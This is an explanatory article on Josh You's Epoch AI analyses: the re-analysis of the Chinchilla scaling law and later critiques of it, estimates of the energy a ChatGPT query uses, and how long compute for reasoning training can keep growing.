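# Josh You's analyses of AI compute, energy use, scaling and revenue at Epoch AI

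## Josh You's role at Epoch AI and the replication of the Chinchilla scaling law

Josh You is a researcher at Epoch AI, a research institute that collects and analyses data on artificial intelligence. Much of his work is estimating figures that AI companies keep private, such as the energy a chatbot query uses or the number of chips each leading company runs. According to his Epoch AI profile, *Josh You*, he has a degree in computer science and mathematics from Carleton College and worked as a software engineer and a content writer before joining the institute.

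He mostly publishes data insights and articles in Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter. A data insight is a short piece that reports one finding from the institute's data and the method behind it. Gradient Updates articles are more informal and represent their authors' views, not the institute's.

Some terms come up throughout his work. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training sets those numbers, mainly by having the model predict the next token in a very large body of text and correcting its errors. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Training and inference both need compute, which means computing work or the capacity to do it. That work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step.

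In April 2024, Josh You co-wrote a research paper on the Chinchilla scaling law. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The Chinchilla law had shaped how companies divided their training budgets.

### What the Chinchilla law was for

A company about to train a model usually knows how much compute it can use. With that amount fixed, training a bigger model means training it on less text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked which N and D give the lowest error for a given C.

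In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that extra compute should go mostly towards making models bigger. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times bigger and using only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded, using three numbered methods, that size and text should grow in equal proportion.

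In Approach 1 they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and picked out, at every level of compute, the run with the lowest loss (the measure of prediction error). In Approach 2 they fixed nine compute budgets, tried a range of model sizes within each, and fitted a parabola to find the size at the bottom of the valley. In Approach 3 they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

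L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks. The best model size for a compute budget C grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α+β). When a = 0.5, model size and the amount of text grow at the same rate.

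The three methods gave similar values for a (0.50, 0.49 and 0.46), but the differences matter more at the scale of a real training budget. At 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, Approach 1 recommended 67 billion parameters and Approach 3 recommended 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to a slight curvature in the data and to a fitting method that treated the low-compute runs as outliers.

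For their test, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size was near the upper end of the range. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 60.0% for Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the industry's rule of thumb.

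### Rebuilding the data from a figure

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You, listed in that order, tried to repeat Approach 3. They trained no models, so "re-analysis" would describe the work better than "replication attempt", the term in their subtitle.

Approach 3 was worth the trouble because its formula gives a loss for any model size and any amount of text, while Approaches 1 and 2 only describe models that split their compute in the best way. A company can use the formula to calculate how much it gives up by training a smaller model for longer to save on inference. Other researchers had used the published values for this purpose. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that Epoch AI's own staff had also relied on these values, among other things to put an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

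DeepMind had not released the underlying data, but it had published a scatter plot in which each dot was a training run, with compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and loss shown by colour. The plot was a vector graphic, which stores the coordinates of every dot. Besiroglu and colleagues converted it to a readable file and translated each dot's position and colour into numbers, which gave them data for 245 of the 400 or more runs. The colour scale has only 256 steps, so each loss is accurate to about 0.01. The vertical axis has no tick marks, so they had to assume that each printed label sat level with its value.

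Five data points were outliers, with losses up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. All five came from large models trained on very little text, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The replication team excluded them and fitted the formula to the other 240.

They fitted the curve by minimising a Huber loss, as in the original paper. This loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few unusual runs don't distort the whole curve. Because the search for the best values can settle on poor ones, they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

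They then measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the 4,000 estimates shows how much the fit depends on which runs were in the sample.

| | Original fit | Replication | Standard error of replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
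| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.512 | 0.018 |

The important differences are in E and β. B's standard error is so large that the big gap between its old and new estimates means little by itself. With the five outliers included, the new parameters still differ from the old ones by far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵⁰). In that fit, β rises further, to 0.45, and a stays at 0.512.

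### What had gone wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an 80% interval for a that ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found this implausible on arithmetic alone. Their own standard error of 0.018 implies an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval fifty times narrower needs 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. With 240 to start from, that makes 600,000. (If one doesn't round the width up from 0.046, the answer is nearer 500,000, which hardly helps.)

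The cause was a mistake in setting up the fitting software. An optimizer adjusts the parameters step by step to find the best fit, and stops once the remaining improvement falls below a set threshold. The original authors had averaged the errors across 400 runs instead of summing them, which made every improvement 400 times smaller, but had left the threshold at its default. The optimizer therefore stopped well short of the best fit. This would also explain the interval, because refits that all stop early, near where they began, give similar results regardless of the data.

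Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original authors, confirmed the error in a Twitter thread. The replicators also found that they could reproduce the published values by making the same mistake on their reconstructed data. This suggests the reconstruction was reasonably accurate, since a badly misread figure would be unlikely to produce the same numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues have not posted a corrected paper, and the public record still lists only the March 2022 version.

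Rounding was a separate problem. The main text of the Chinchilla paper gives the exponents as 0.34 and 0.28, while its source file has more precise values, close to 0.339 and 0.285. The difference matters because the exponents apply to numbers in the billions. At 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 instead of 0.285 raises the data penalty from 0.30 to 0.34. In the first version of the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues used the rounded values, found that the formula missed the observed losses by 0.05 on average, and concluded that it failed to fit the data. In the revised version, they attribute most of that poor fit to rounding. The more precise original values still fit significantly worse than their own estimates, but the criticism is milder than the April 2024 abstract suggested.

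### The best ratio under each fit

What the correction does to the advice can be worked out by hand. At the best split of a budget, shifting a little compute from parameters to tokens gains nothing. In the formula this happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining that with C = 6ND gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

Chinchilla's budget was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so C/6 is 9.8 × 10²².

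With the replication's values (to four decimals, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658), the first factor is 69.9 and the second is 0.263, which gives a ratio of about 18 tokens per parameter. The resulting model has 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, very nearly matching the model DeepMind built.

With the original values from the table, the first factor is 0.593 and the second is 97.6. The ratio is about 58 tokens per parameter, or 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. This is the 40-billion-parameter recommendation that Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed and explained away. Using the printed two-decimal exponents would have given a ratio of 93.

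Besiroglu and colleagues give the two ratios as about 20 and about 70, but in both fits the ratio changes with the compute budget because α and β are not equal. It rises under the original values, reaching 70 at around 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and falls slowly under the replication's values, to about 16 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The replication therefore corrected one of DeepMind's three methods, and the corrected result supported the original paper's main advice that model size and training data should grow roughly together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The error did not affect Chinchilla because its designers had followed the other two methods.

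This support is imprecise at large scale, however. At 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs have since passed, the replication's 80% interval runs from 4 to 40 training tokens per parameter, too wide for a company to plan a training run from it alone. The low end corresponds to a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, and the high end to one with 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion.

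### Criticism and re-analysis

Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, repeated the extraction from the original PDF in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). His compute values matched the replication's to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10%. He traced the difference to the missing tick marks. The replicators had estimated the height of the label text, and he thought their estimate was wrong.

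Besiroglu replied that the dashed line Jones had used as his 40-billion mark was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. Jones checked this against a neighbouring plot, put the line at 39.554 billion, and noted that the shift was enough to create the 10% difference, so the error may have been in Jones's reference point. The difference has little effect on the fit. Using Jones's model sizes changes A from 514.0 to 548.5, but E and both exponents stay the same to two decimal places. (The replication's equation, as first printed, had a slightly higher A than its table.)

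In September 2025, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues examined the same worry more extensively in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that the model sizes in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous, because the listed sizes differ from those calculated from the paper's own descriptions of the models by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. They reran the replication's code with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time.

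They then deliberately distorted the sizes. Multiplying them all by a constant changed the level of the ratio but left it flat across budgets, since A absorbs nearly all of the change. Adding a constant, by contrast, gave values of α from 0.20 to 0.48 and made the best ratio rise or fall with the budget. This second error is easy to make, because researchers differ on whether to count the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla, but their evidence covers only mislabelled sizes and comes from the same few hundred runs.

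Independent support for Chinchilla's advice has to come from new training runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's older law on two datasets, corrected three problems in its setup, and found excellent agreement with Chinchilla. This is probably better evidence than any refit of the old data.

### How far such fits can be trusted

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the replication's data and got almost the same parameters (α = 0.347, β = 0.367). But a small neural network predicted held-out runs with about half the formula's error, and the fitted values shifted noticeably with the range of data included. When they fitted each model size separately, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, although the formula assumes a single value. Their neural network still supported the Chinchilla advice to increase model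 size and training text at nearly the same rate.

Even the choice of outliers is unsettled. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) starts from the same 245 points but fits a different formula and excludes ten points as outliers, because removing fewer or more made the results less certain.

The choice of training runs also affects the fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, for models trained on the same Wikipedia text, the fitted value of A was 4.26 million with one selection of runs and 239 with another.

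In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that Approach 2's parabolas give biased answers even on perfect artificial data whenever α and β differ. They also used the replication's technique to extract data for Meta's Llama 3 model from a figure. On that data, Approach 2's estimate of how much training text to use was about 60% higher than Approach 3's, which they estimate would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million. On Chinchilla's own data, they estimate the waste at 37.9% of the budget, or 12.5% after removing problem runs. They recommend Approach 3, the method You and his co-authors repaired, but their findings also weaken the replication's argument that its fit must be right because it agreed with Approach 2.

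The additive form of the equation may itself be wrong. It treats the penalty for a small model and the penalty for little text as unrelated. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) measured the two together across hundreds of runs and found that increasing model size and text together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Their version raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which cuts the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The best ratios of text to model size under the two formulas diverge as compute budgets grow and differ a hundredfold at the scale of frontier models.

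The additive formula is least accurate when model size and the amount of training text are most out of balance, and many companies now train models this way. A small model costs less to run, so a developer who expects heavy use will train it on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that treats the 20-to-1 rule as reproduced and robust, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Although the rule was never meant for such a model, researchers have used the formula for models like it, and its forecasts need the most caution at these ratios.

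The most direct challenge to the replication's procedure came in October 2026. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard method, which runs an optimizer from each point in a grid of starting values, to four datasets, including the one You and his co-authors had rebuilt. They then looked for other parameter values that fitted the data at least as well, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training run. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of that spread came from imperfect searching, and denser grids generally narrowed it. The replicators fixed the fault in the original fit by running the optimizer for longer, but that doesn't guarantee that the search found the best values, or that other values wouldn't fit just as well and give a quite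 different forecast.

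## How much energy a ChatGPT query uses

In February 2025, You tested a widely repeated claim that one ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, he estimated that a typical query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the older figure. A 10-watt LED bulb uses that much in just under two minutes. You credited Alex Erben and Ege Erdil with substantial help on the research and calculations.

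### Where the 3 watt-hour claim came from

The claim goes back to Alex de Vries, who studies the environmental impact of digital technology. De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, based his estimate on a remark by the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model could cost ten times as much as a keyword search. He assumed, without measuring it, that electricity use would rise in the same proportion, and multiplied the 0.3 watt-hours that Google (2009) had reported for a search by ten to get 3 watt-hours. The search figure was also 14 years old by then. Josh You thought a modern search could use less energy, because hardware has improved, or more, because Google has added AI features.

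De Vries had a cross-check from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated in February 2023 that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, to answer 195 million requests a day. At their full power of 6.5 kilowatts each, those servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, so each request would use at most 2.9 watt-hours.

That server count assumed very long answers. SemiAnalysis' *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* lists a sequence length of 4,000 tokens and an average response of 2,000, which You read as 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, though a sequence length can also mean input and output together. Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words, far more than most chatbot answers. About a week later, Patel and Ahmad (2023) reported in SemiAnalysis' *Peeling The Onion’s Layers* that 84 real answers from Bing's chatbot averaged around 350 tokens.

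De Vries also cited a measurement of about 4 watt-hours per request for BLOOM, an open research model with 176 billion parameters. Josh You discounted this figure because BLOOM's servers handled only 558 requests an hour and did not use batching, the standard practice of processing many requests together so that they share each read of the model's parameters from memory.

### The calculation

You took GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, as his reference. Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. He assumed 100 billion active parameters and a 500-token answer:

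500 tokens × 2 FLOP × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at its peak, so the answer would need about 0.1 seconds of one chip's time. At 10% of peak, it needs about one second. (Users wait longer than this, because the chip is working on many answers at once.) An H100 and its share of the server and data centre can draw up to 1,500 watts, and You assumed 70% of that on average:

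1,500 watts × 70% × 1 second = 1,050 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 watt-hours

Josh You assumes a response a quarter as long as SemiAnalysis did, and a model with 100 billion active parameters instead of 175 billion. If energy use is proportional to both response length and active parameters, these two changes account for a factor of seven in the tenfold difference between the estimates. Most of the rest is due to newer chips.

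### How firm the assumptions are

Josh You tried to err on the high side at each step of his energy estimate. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters in total, give or take a factor of two. He took the top of that range, 400 billion, and assumed that the model used a quarter of them, or 100 billion, at a time. Models that use only some of their parameters at a time are called mixtures of experts. The design was common among leading models, and DeepSeek-V3 used only about one parameter in 18. GPT-4o's active parameters could therefore number well below 100 billion, although nobody outside OpenAI knew the true figure.

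The estimate also assumes a longer answer than is typical. In a large set of chatbot conversations that Josh You consulted, responses averaged 260 to 270 tokens. His choice of chip could make the estimate too low, since OpenAI still had some older A100s, or too high, since it was going to move to more efficient successors.

Josh You had to do more work to justify the 10% utilization figure, which is the share of its peak speed that the chip delivers. Training runs often reach 30–50%, but inference is less efficient because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. He had no figures from OpenAI, so he estimated utilization from the prices of open models. Any company can download and host these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs.

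Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to generate a million tokens. An H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent. At full speed, using the low-precision 8-bit arithmetic that is standard among the model's hosts, it would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. A million tokens should then cost about 22 cents, but hosts charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, they needed roughly 16 times as many chips as they would at perfect utilization. Josh You rounded this to 10.

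Taken literally, those prices imply about 6% utilization of the 8-bit speed, but You applied his 10% to the 16-bit speed, which is half as fast. The two simplifications roughly cancel out, since the prices imply about 13% of the 16-bit speed. That would lower the estimate to 0.23 watt-hours, and any profit margin would lower it further. The bigger doubt is whether Llama 3.1 405B is a good guide to GPT-4o, because it uses every parameter for every token and GPT-4o probably doesn't.

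The power figures are better supported. A server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and the data centre adds another 10–20%. Researchers at Microsoft Azure measured chips running at 60–80% of their rated power under a steady stream of requests. Josh You thought 70% was probably a little high for a real service, where chips sometimes sit idle.

Other assumptions about parameters, utilization and answer length could lower the estimate to about 0.1 watt-hours or raise it to between 1 and 4 watt-hours. The old figure of 3 watt-hours is within that range, so although Josh You made a good case that it was too high for GPT-4o, he could not rule it out.

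### Why long inputs cost more

The 0.3 watt-hour figure excludes the energy used to process the question, which is negligible for a typed sentence. A model has to process the whole input before it generates a response. Part of that work, called attention, relates the tokens to one another, and doubling the length of the input quadruples the computation this takes. Josh You and his colleagues estimated that a query uses about 2.5 watt-hours with a 10,000-token input, such as a long magazine article, and almost 40 watt-hours with 100,000 tokens, or roughly 200 pages.

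The server uses this energy only once per document, because it stores the results and reuses them for later messages in the same chat. The 40 watt-hour estimate may also be too high. Google was already offering models that accepted one to two million tokens, so Josh You thought it had almost certainly found a more efficient method. He didn't know whether OpenAI had done the same.

### Total use, training and chip manufacture

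OpenAI's users were sending about a billion messages a day. At 0.3 watt-hours each, that comes to 300 megawatt-hours a day, or a constant 12.5 megawatts. Josh You estimates that training a model like GPT-4o took 20–25 megawatts for about three months, or around 49 gigawatt-hours. Answering a billion messages a day for the nine months that GPT-4o had been available would have taken 82 gigawatt-hours.

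He left training out of the figure per query because that energy is used upfront and an extra query does not add to it. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to ask a question, but less so for measuring ChatGPT's whole footprint. Where he did count training, he included only the final run. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview, that companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models.

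Josh You had only rough comparisons for the energy used to make chips. Making the hardware accounted for 11.2 tonnes of BLOOM's training emissions, and electricity accounted for 24.7 tonnes. BLOOM was trained on low-carbon French power, so manufacturing's share of the energy was smaller than its share of the emissions. TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips, used an average of 2.7 gigawatts in 2023, about as much as the AI chips it produced that year would draw. But those chips run for several years, and much of TSMC's output isn't for AI. You concluded that making the chips probably takes much less energy than running them.

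### The figures companies published later

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. In the passage, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes in full, Altman did not explain how the figure was calculated, what counts as a query, or whether it includes cooling, idle servers or reasoning models. His figure is close to You's estimate, but it is an average across ChatGPT, while You's is for one model and one length of answer, so the match may be partly luck.

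*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025), which Google published in August, measured the energy used by the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, and the processors and memory around them used 0.06. Idle machines kept in reserve added 0.02, as did data-centre overhead such as cooling. The total excludes training, users' own devices and the networks that carry prompts to Google. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

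Elsworth and colleagues defined "median" in an unusual way. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each of Google's models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort a plain average. For the same reason, multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total energy use.

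They also found that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. So an estimate of several watt-hours for an early chatbot was not absurd, and such estimates can quickly become outdated.

Microsoft researchers reached a similar result with a different method. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query, with the middle half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60. The estimate is based on benchmark measurements of how many tokens per second H100 servers produce when running large open models. It is probably the best support for You's figure because it uses measured speeds instead of his guess about utilization. It is not fully independent, because the researchers also assumed 70% power. Their typical answer was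 shorter than his, at 300 tokens.

### What a typical query leaves out

Critics mainly object to how people use the 0.3 watt-hour figure. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), reposted on the website Skeptical Science, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather complains that consumers have heard reassuringly small numbers, including Epoch AI's, that are hard to reconcile with AI's enormous total demand. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) similarly notes that even at 0.3 watt-hours a query, mass adoption adds up to 750 megawatt-hours a day.

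Josh You had already conceded much of this. He wrote that reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before answering, probably used more energy, and that OpenAI's Deep Research tool certainly did. But he thought reasoning models were still much less popular than GPT-4o, and that most chatbot users didn't need them. He left out image generation and voice conversations. He also said he did not dismiss concerns about AI's overall effect, since by some estimates it could use around 10% of US electricity by 2030.

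He acknowledged that his evidence on reasoning models was thin. He put five questions from his own chat history to o1 and o3-mini, and both produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Harder problems need far more tokens. Oviedo and colleagues modelled long queries with a median of 5,000 output tokens and estimated 3.91 watt-hours per query. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that open models scoring above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer, counting only the graphics chips.

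A typical figure is also a poor basis for estimating total energy use, which depends on the mean. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated a mix of chat, document, coding and reasoning requests. The median request used 0.297 watt-hours, almost exactly You's figure, but the mean was 0.797, and the most demanding tenth of requests used 58% of the energy. Some prompts also set off further model calls that the user never sees. Because of these two effects, a university that multiplied a typical figure by its number of prompts would underestimate its AI electricity use by a factor of about 3.4.

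Josh You did this multiplication himself and got 12.5 megawatts. With the same gap between median and mean, he would have gotten about 34 megawatts. However, Garland and Heneghan chose their mix of tasks rather than observing it, and ChatGPT's traffic in early 2025 was probably simpler. If Altman's "average" was a true mean, You's total was close at the time.

### Where the estimate stands in 2026

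For ordinary chat, the 0.3 watt-hours has held up. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and adjusted them to count the same equipment. Five of them, including You's, describe a default chatbot or a typical large model, and they all fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. Other uses are far more expensive, and the evidence for them is weaker:

| Use | Bahi's reference value (range), watt-hours | Basis |
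|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | Seven estimates |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 (1.1–34) | Ten estimates, nine from one modelling study |
| Short video clip | 124 (4.3–944) | Three estimates for open models |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | One analysis of personal usage logs |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | Two analyses of personal usage logs |

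A coding agent uses so much because a single instruction can set off many model calls, each of which includes the conversation and files so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub's Copilot agent, whose median request contains 68,000 tokens of context and produces 247 tokens of output. The server has already stored about 93% of that context from earlier calls. You's estimate for long inputs would therefore be much too high for each call, because he assumed that the server processes the whole input afresh. No provider discloses how much energy reusing stored context takes, which Bahi identifies as the main source of uncertainty in the agent figures.

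Simon Couch, one of the developers behind those figures, objected in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) that most discussion of AI's environmental impact focuses on a "median query". He estimated that his heavy use of Claude Code consumed as much energy each day as about 4,400 typical queries, which Willison (2026) likens to running a dishwasher once.

Direct measurements of agents' energy use are still rare, and they don't reflect commercial conditions. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports about 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, for one software-repair task from the SWE-bench test. The researchers ran a single agent with no batching, so a busy commercial service should use less energy per task. The lack of batching also made BLOOM a poor guide to ChatGPT's energy use.

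Ostrovsky's overview for Epoch AI, updated in July 2026, gives a higher figure than You's, about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. This includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which You left out, so it does not mean that answering a message takes twice as much energy as he thought. Ostrovsky estimates that a response takes roughly 100 trillion operations, the same 10¹⁴ FLOP that You calculated for GPT-4o. An average American household would still have to send over 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

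Epoch AI's assumptions about a typical request have changed more. Josh You assumed 500 tokens of output and a negligible input. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a 2026 analysis of computing supply and demand, "general" use means 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and agents take in 25,000 or 128,000 tokens. Ordinary chat accounts for very little of AI's total power demand, which Ostrovsky puts at tens of gigawatts worldwide. The 750 megawatt-hours a day in *The environmental impact of ICT* equals a constant draw of only 31 megawatts.

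## How far reasoning training can scale

In a May 2025 Gradient Updates article for Epoch AI, Josh You asked how long companies could keep multiplying the compute they used to train reasoning models. His energy estimate three months earlier had left these models out.

After pre-training on text, a reasoning model practises hard problems and gets feedback on its solutions. Josh You calls this form of reinforcement learning "reasoning training". OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for this training as o1, which had come out four months earlier. The total compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training could grow faster than that only because it had started so small. Once it took up most of a company's training budget, it could grow no faster than the budget.

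### The evidence on reasoning compute

The tenfold figure comes from a chart that OpenAI showed when it launched o3. It plots scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against training compute, but the presenters did not say what kind of compute they meant. Josh You thought it was almost certainly reasoning compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scored around 25%, and a model with so little training in total would probably do very badly on AIME. A chart of total compute would also imply that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 without finishing their pre-training. His reading is convincing, but the chart gives only a ratio between two models from one company.

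For an absolute figure, he relied mainly on DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores were very close to o1's. His colleague Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of pre-training. Josh You considered this a reasonable baseline for o1, but o1 was probably a bigger model, since it cost much more to run, and bigger models need more compute per training token. He also didn't know which company trained more efficiently. DeepSeek had fewer chips and more reason to economise, but OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

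Josh You also estimated the compute used in reasoning training for two other models, based on details published by Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours of H100 time for the reasoning stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. At 30% of the chip's peak speed, that is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute Meta had used to pre-train the underlying model. The reasoning training for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had 90 rounds, each with eight attempts at each of 64 problems. He guessed that an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, for a total of 460 million. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 15,000 times less than R1.

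He doubted that much could be inferred about o1 or o3 from these two figures. Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so part of the ability came from training that another company had done. Still, the figures show that a high benchmark score is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning a developer has done.

His last clue was a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were quickly increasing their spending towards hundreds of millions. Josh You couldn't tell whether the small amounts described any real model, and he assumed that Amodei was guessing about competitors. But Amodei clearly believed that no company had yet spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement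 learning. At the price DeepSeek paid for its compute, that much money would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as the largest training runs used at the time.

Josh You concluded that reasoning training for o1, and most likely o3, was still below that level, though probably not by many factors of ten.

### When the growth would have to slow

Suppose reasoning compute starts at R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest total is 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap of 167 times. Reasoning compute grows tenfold every four months and the total grows fourfold a year. They are equal after t months, when:

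6 × 10²³ × 10^(t/4) = 10²⁶ × 4^(t/12)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives 0.25t − 0.05t = 2.22, so t is about 11 months. Both would then stand at about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. You allowed for tenfold growth every three to five months, which moves the date to between 8 and 15 months. The starting point matters about as much:

| Reasoning compute at the start | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
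|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (a little below Llama-Nemotron Ultra) | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (ten times DeepSeek-R1) | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |

The bottom row applies if o1 used as much reasoning compute as R1 and o3 used ten times more. Counted from May 2025, the dates run from September 2025 to January 2027. You's own estimate of "within a year or so" falls near the middle of that range. Changing the growth rate of the total to threefold or fivefold a year moves the 11-month figure by only about half a month. If companies kept half their training budget for pre-training, they would reach the limit about a month and a half sooner.

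Compute growth must slow, almost as a matter of arithmetic, but Josh You was less sure that progress in reasoning models would slow with it, and wrote only that it "may". Whether it does depends on how much of the progress came from extra compute. In the charts that OpenAI and DeepSeek had published, scores rose by a roughly equal amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. Tenfold growth every four months gives three tenfold steps a year, while fourfold annual growth gives 0.6 of a step on a logarithmic scale. If compute were the only source of improvement, progress would fall to a fifth of its earlier pace.

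Josh You doubted that compute growth was the only source of reasoning models' gains. Better data or algorithms might explain most of the gains so far, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed. Other problems could stop the scaling earlier. Developers might run out of suitable problems for models to practise on, and he didn't know how well the training carried over to fields less clear-cut than mathematics and code. Companies might also need many side experiments to find which problems and methods work, and he had no data on what those cost. Still, he thought it very likely that reasoning models would improve beyond o3, partly because OpenAI's researchers, who knew what was coming next, were so confident of further progress.

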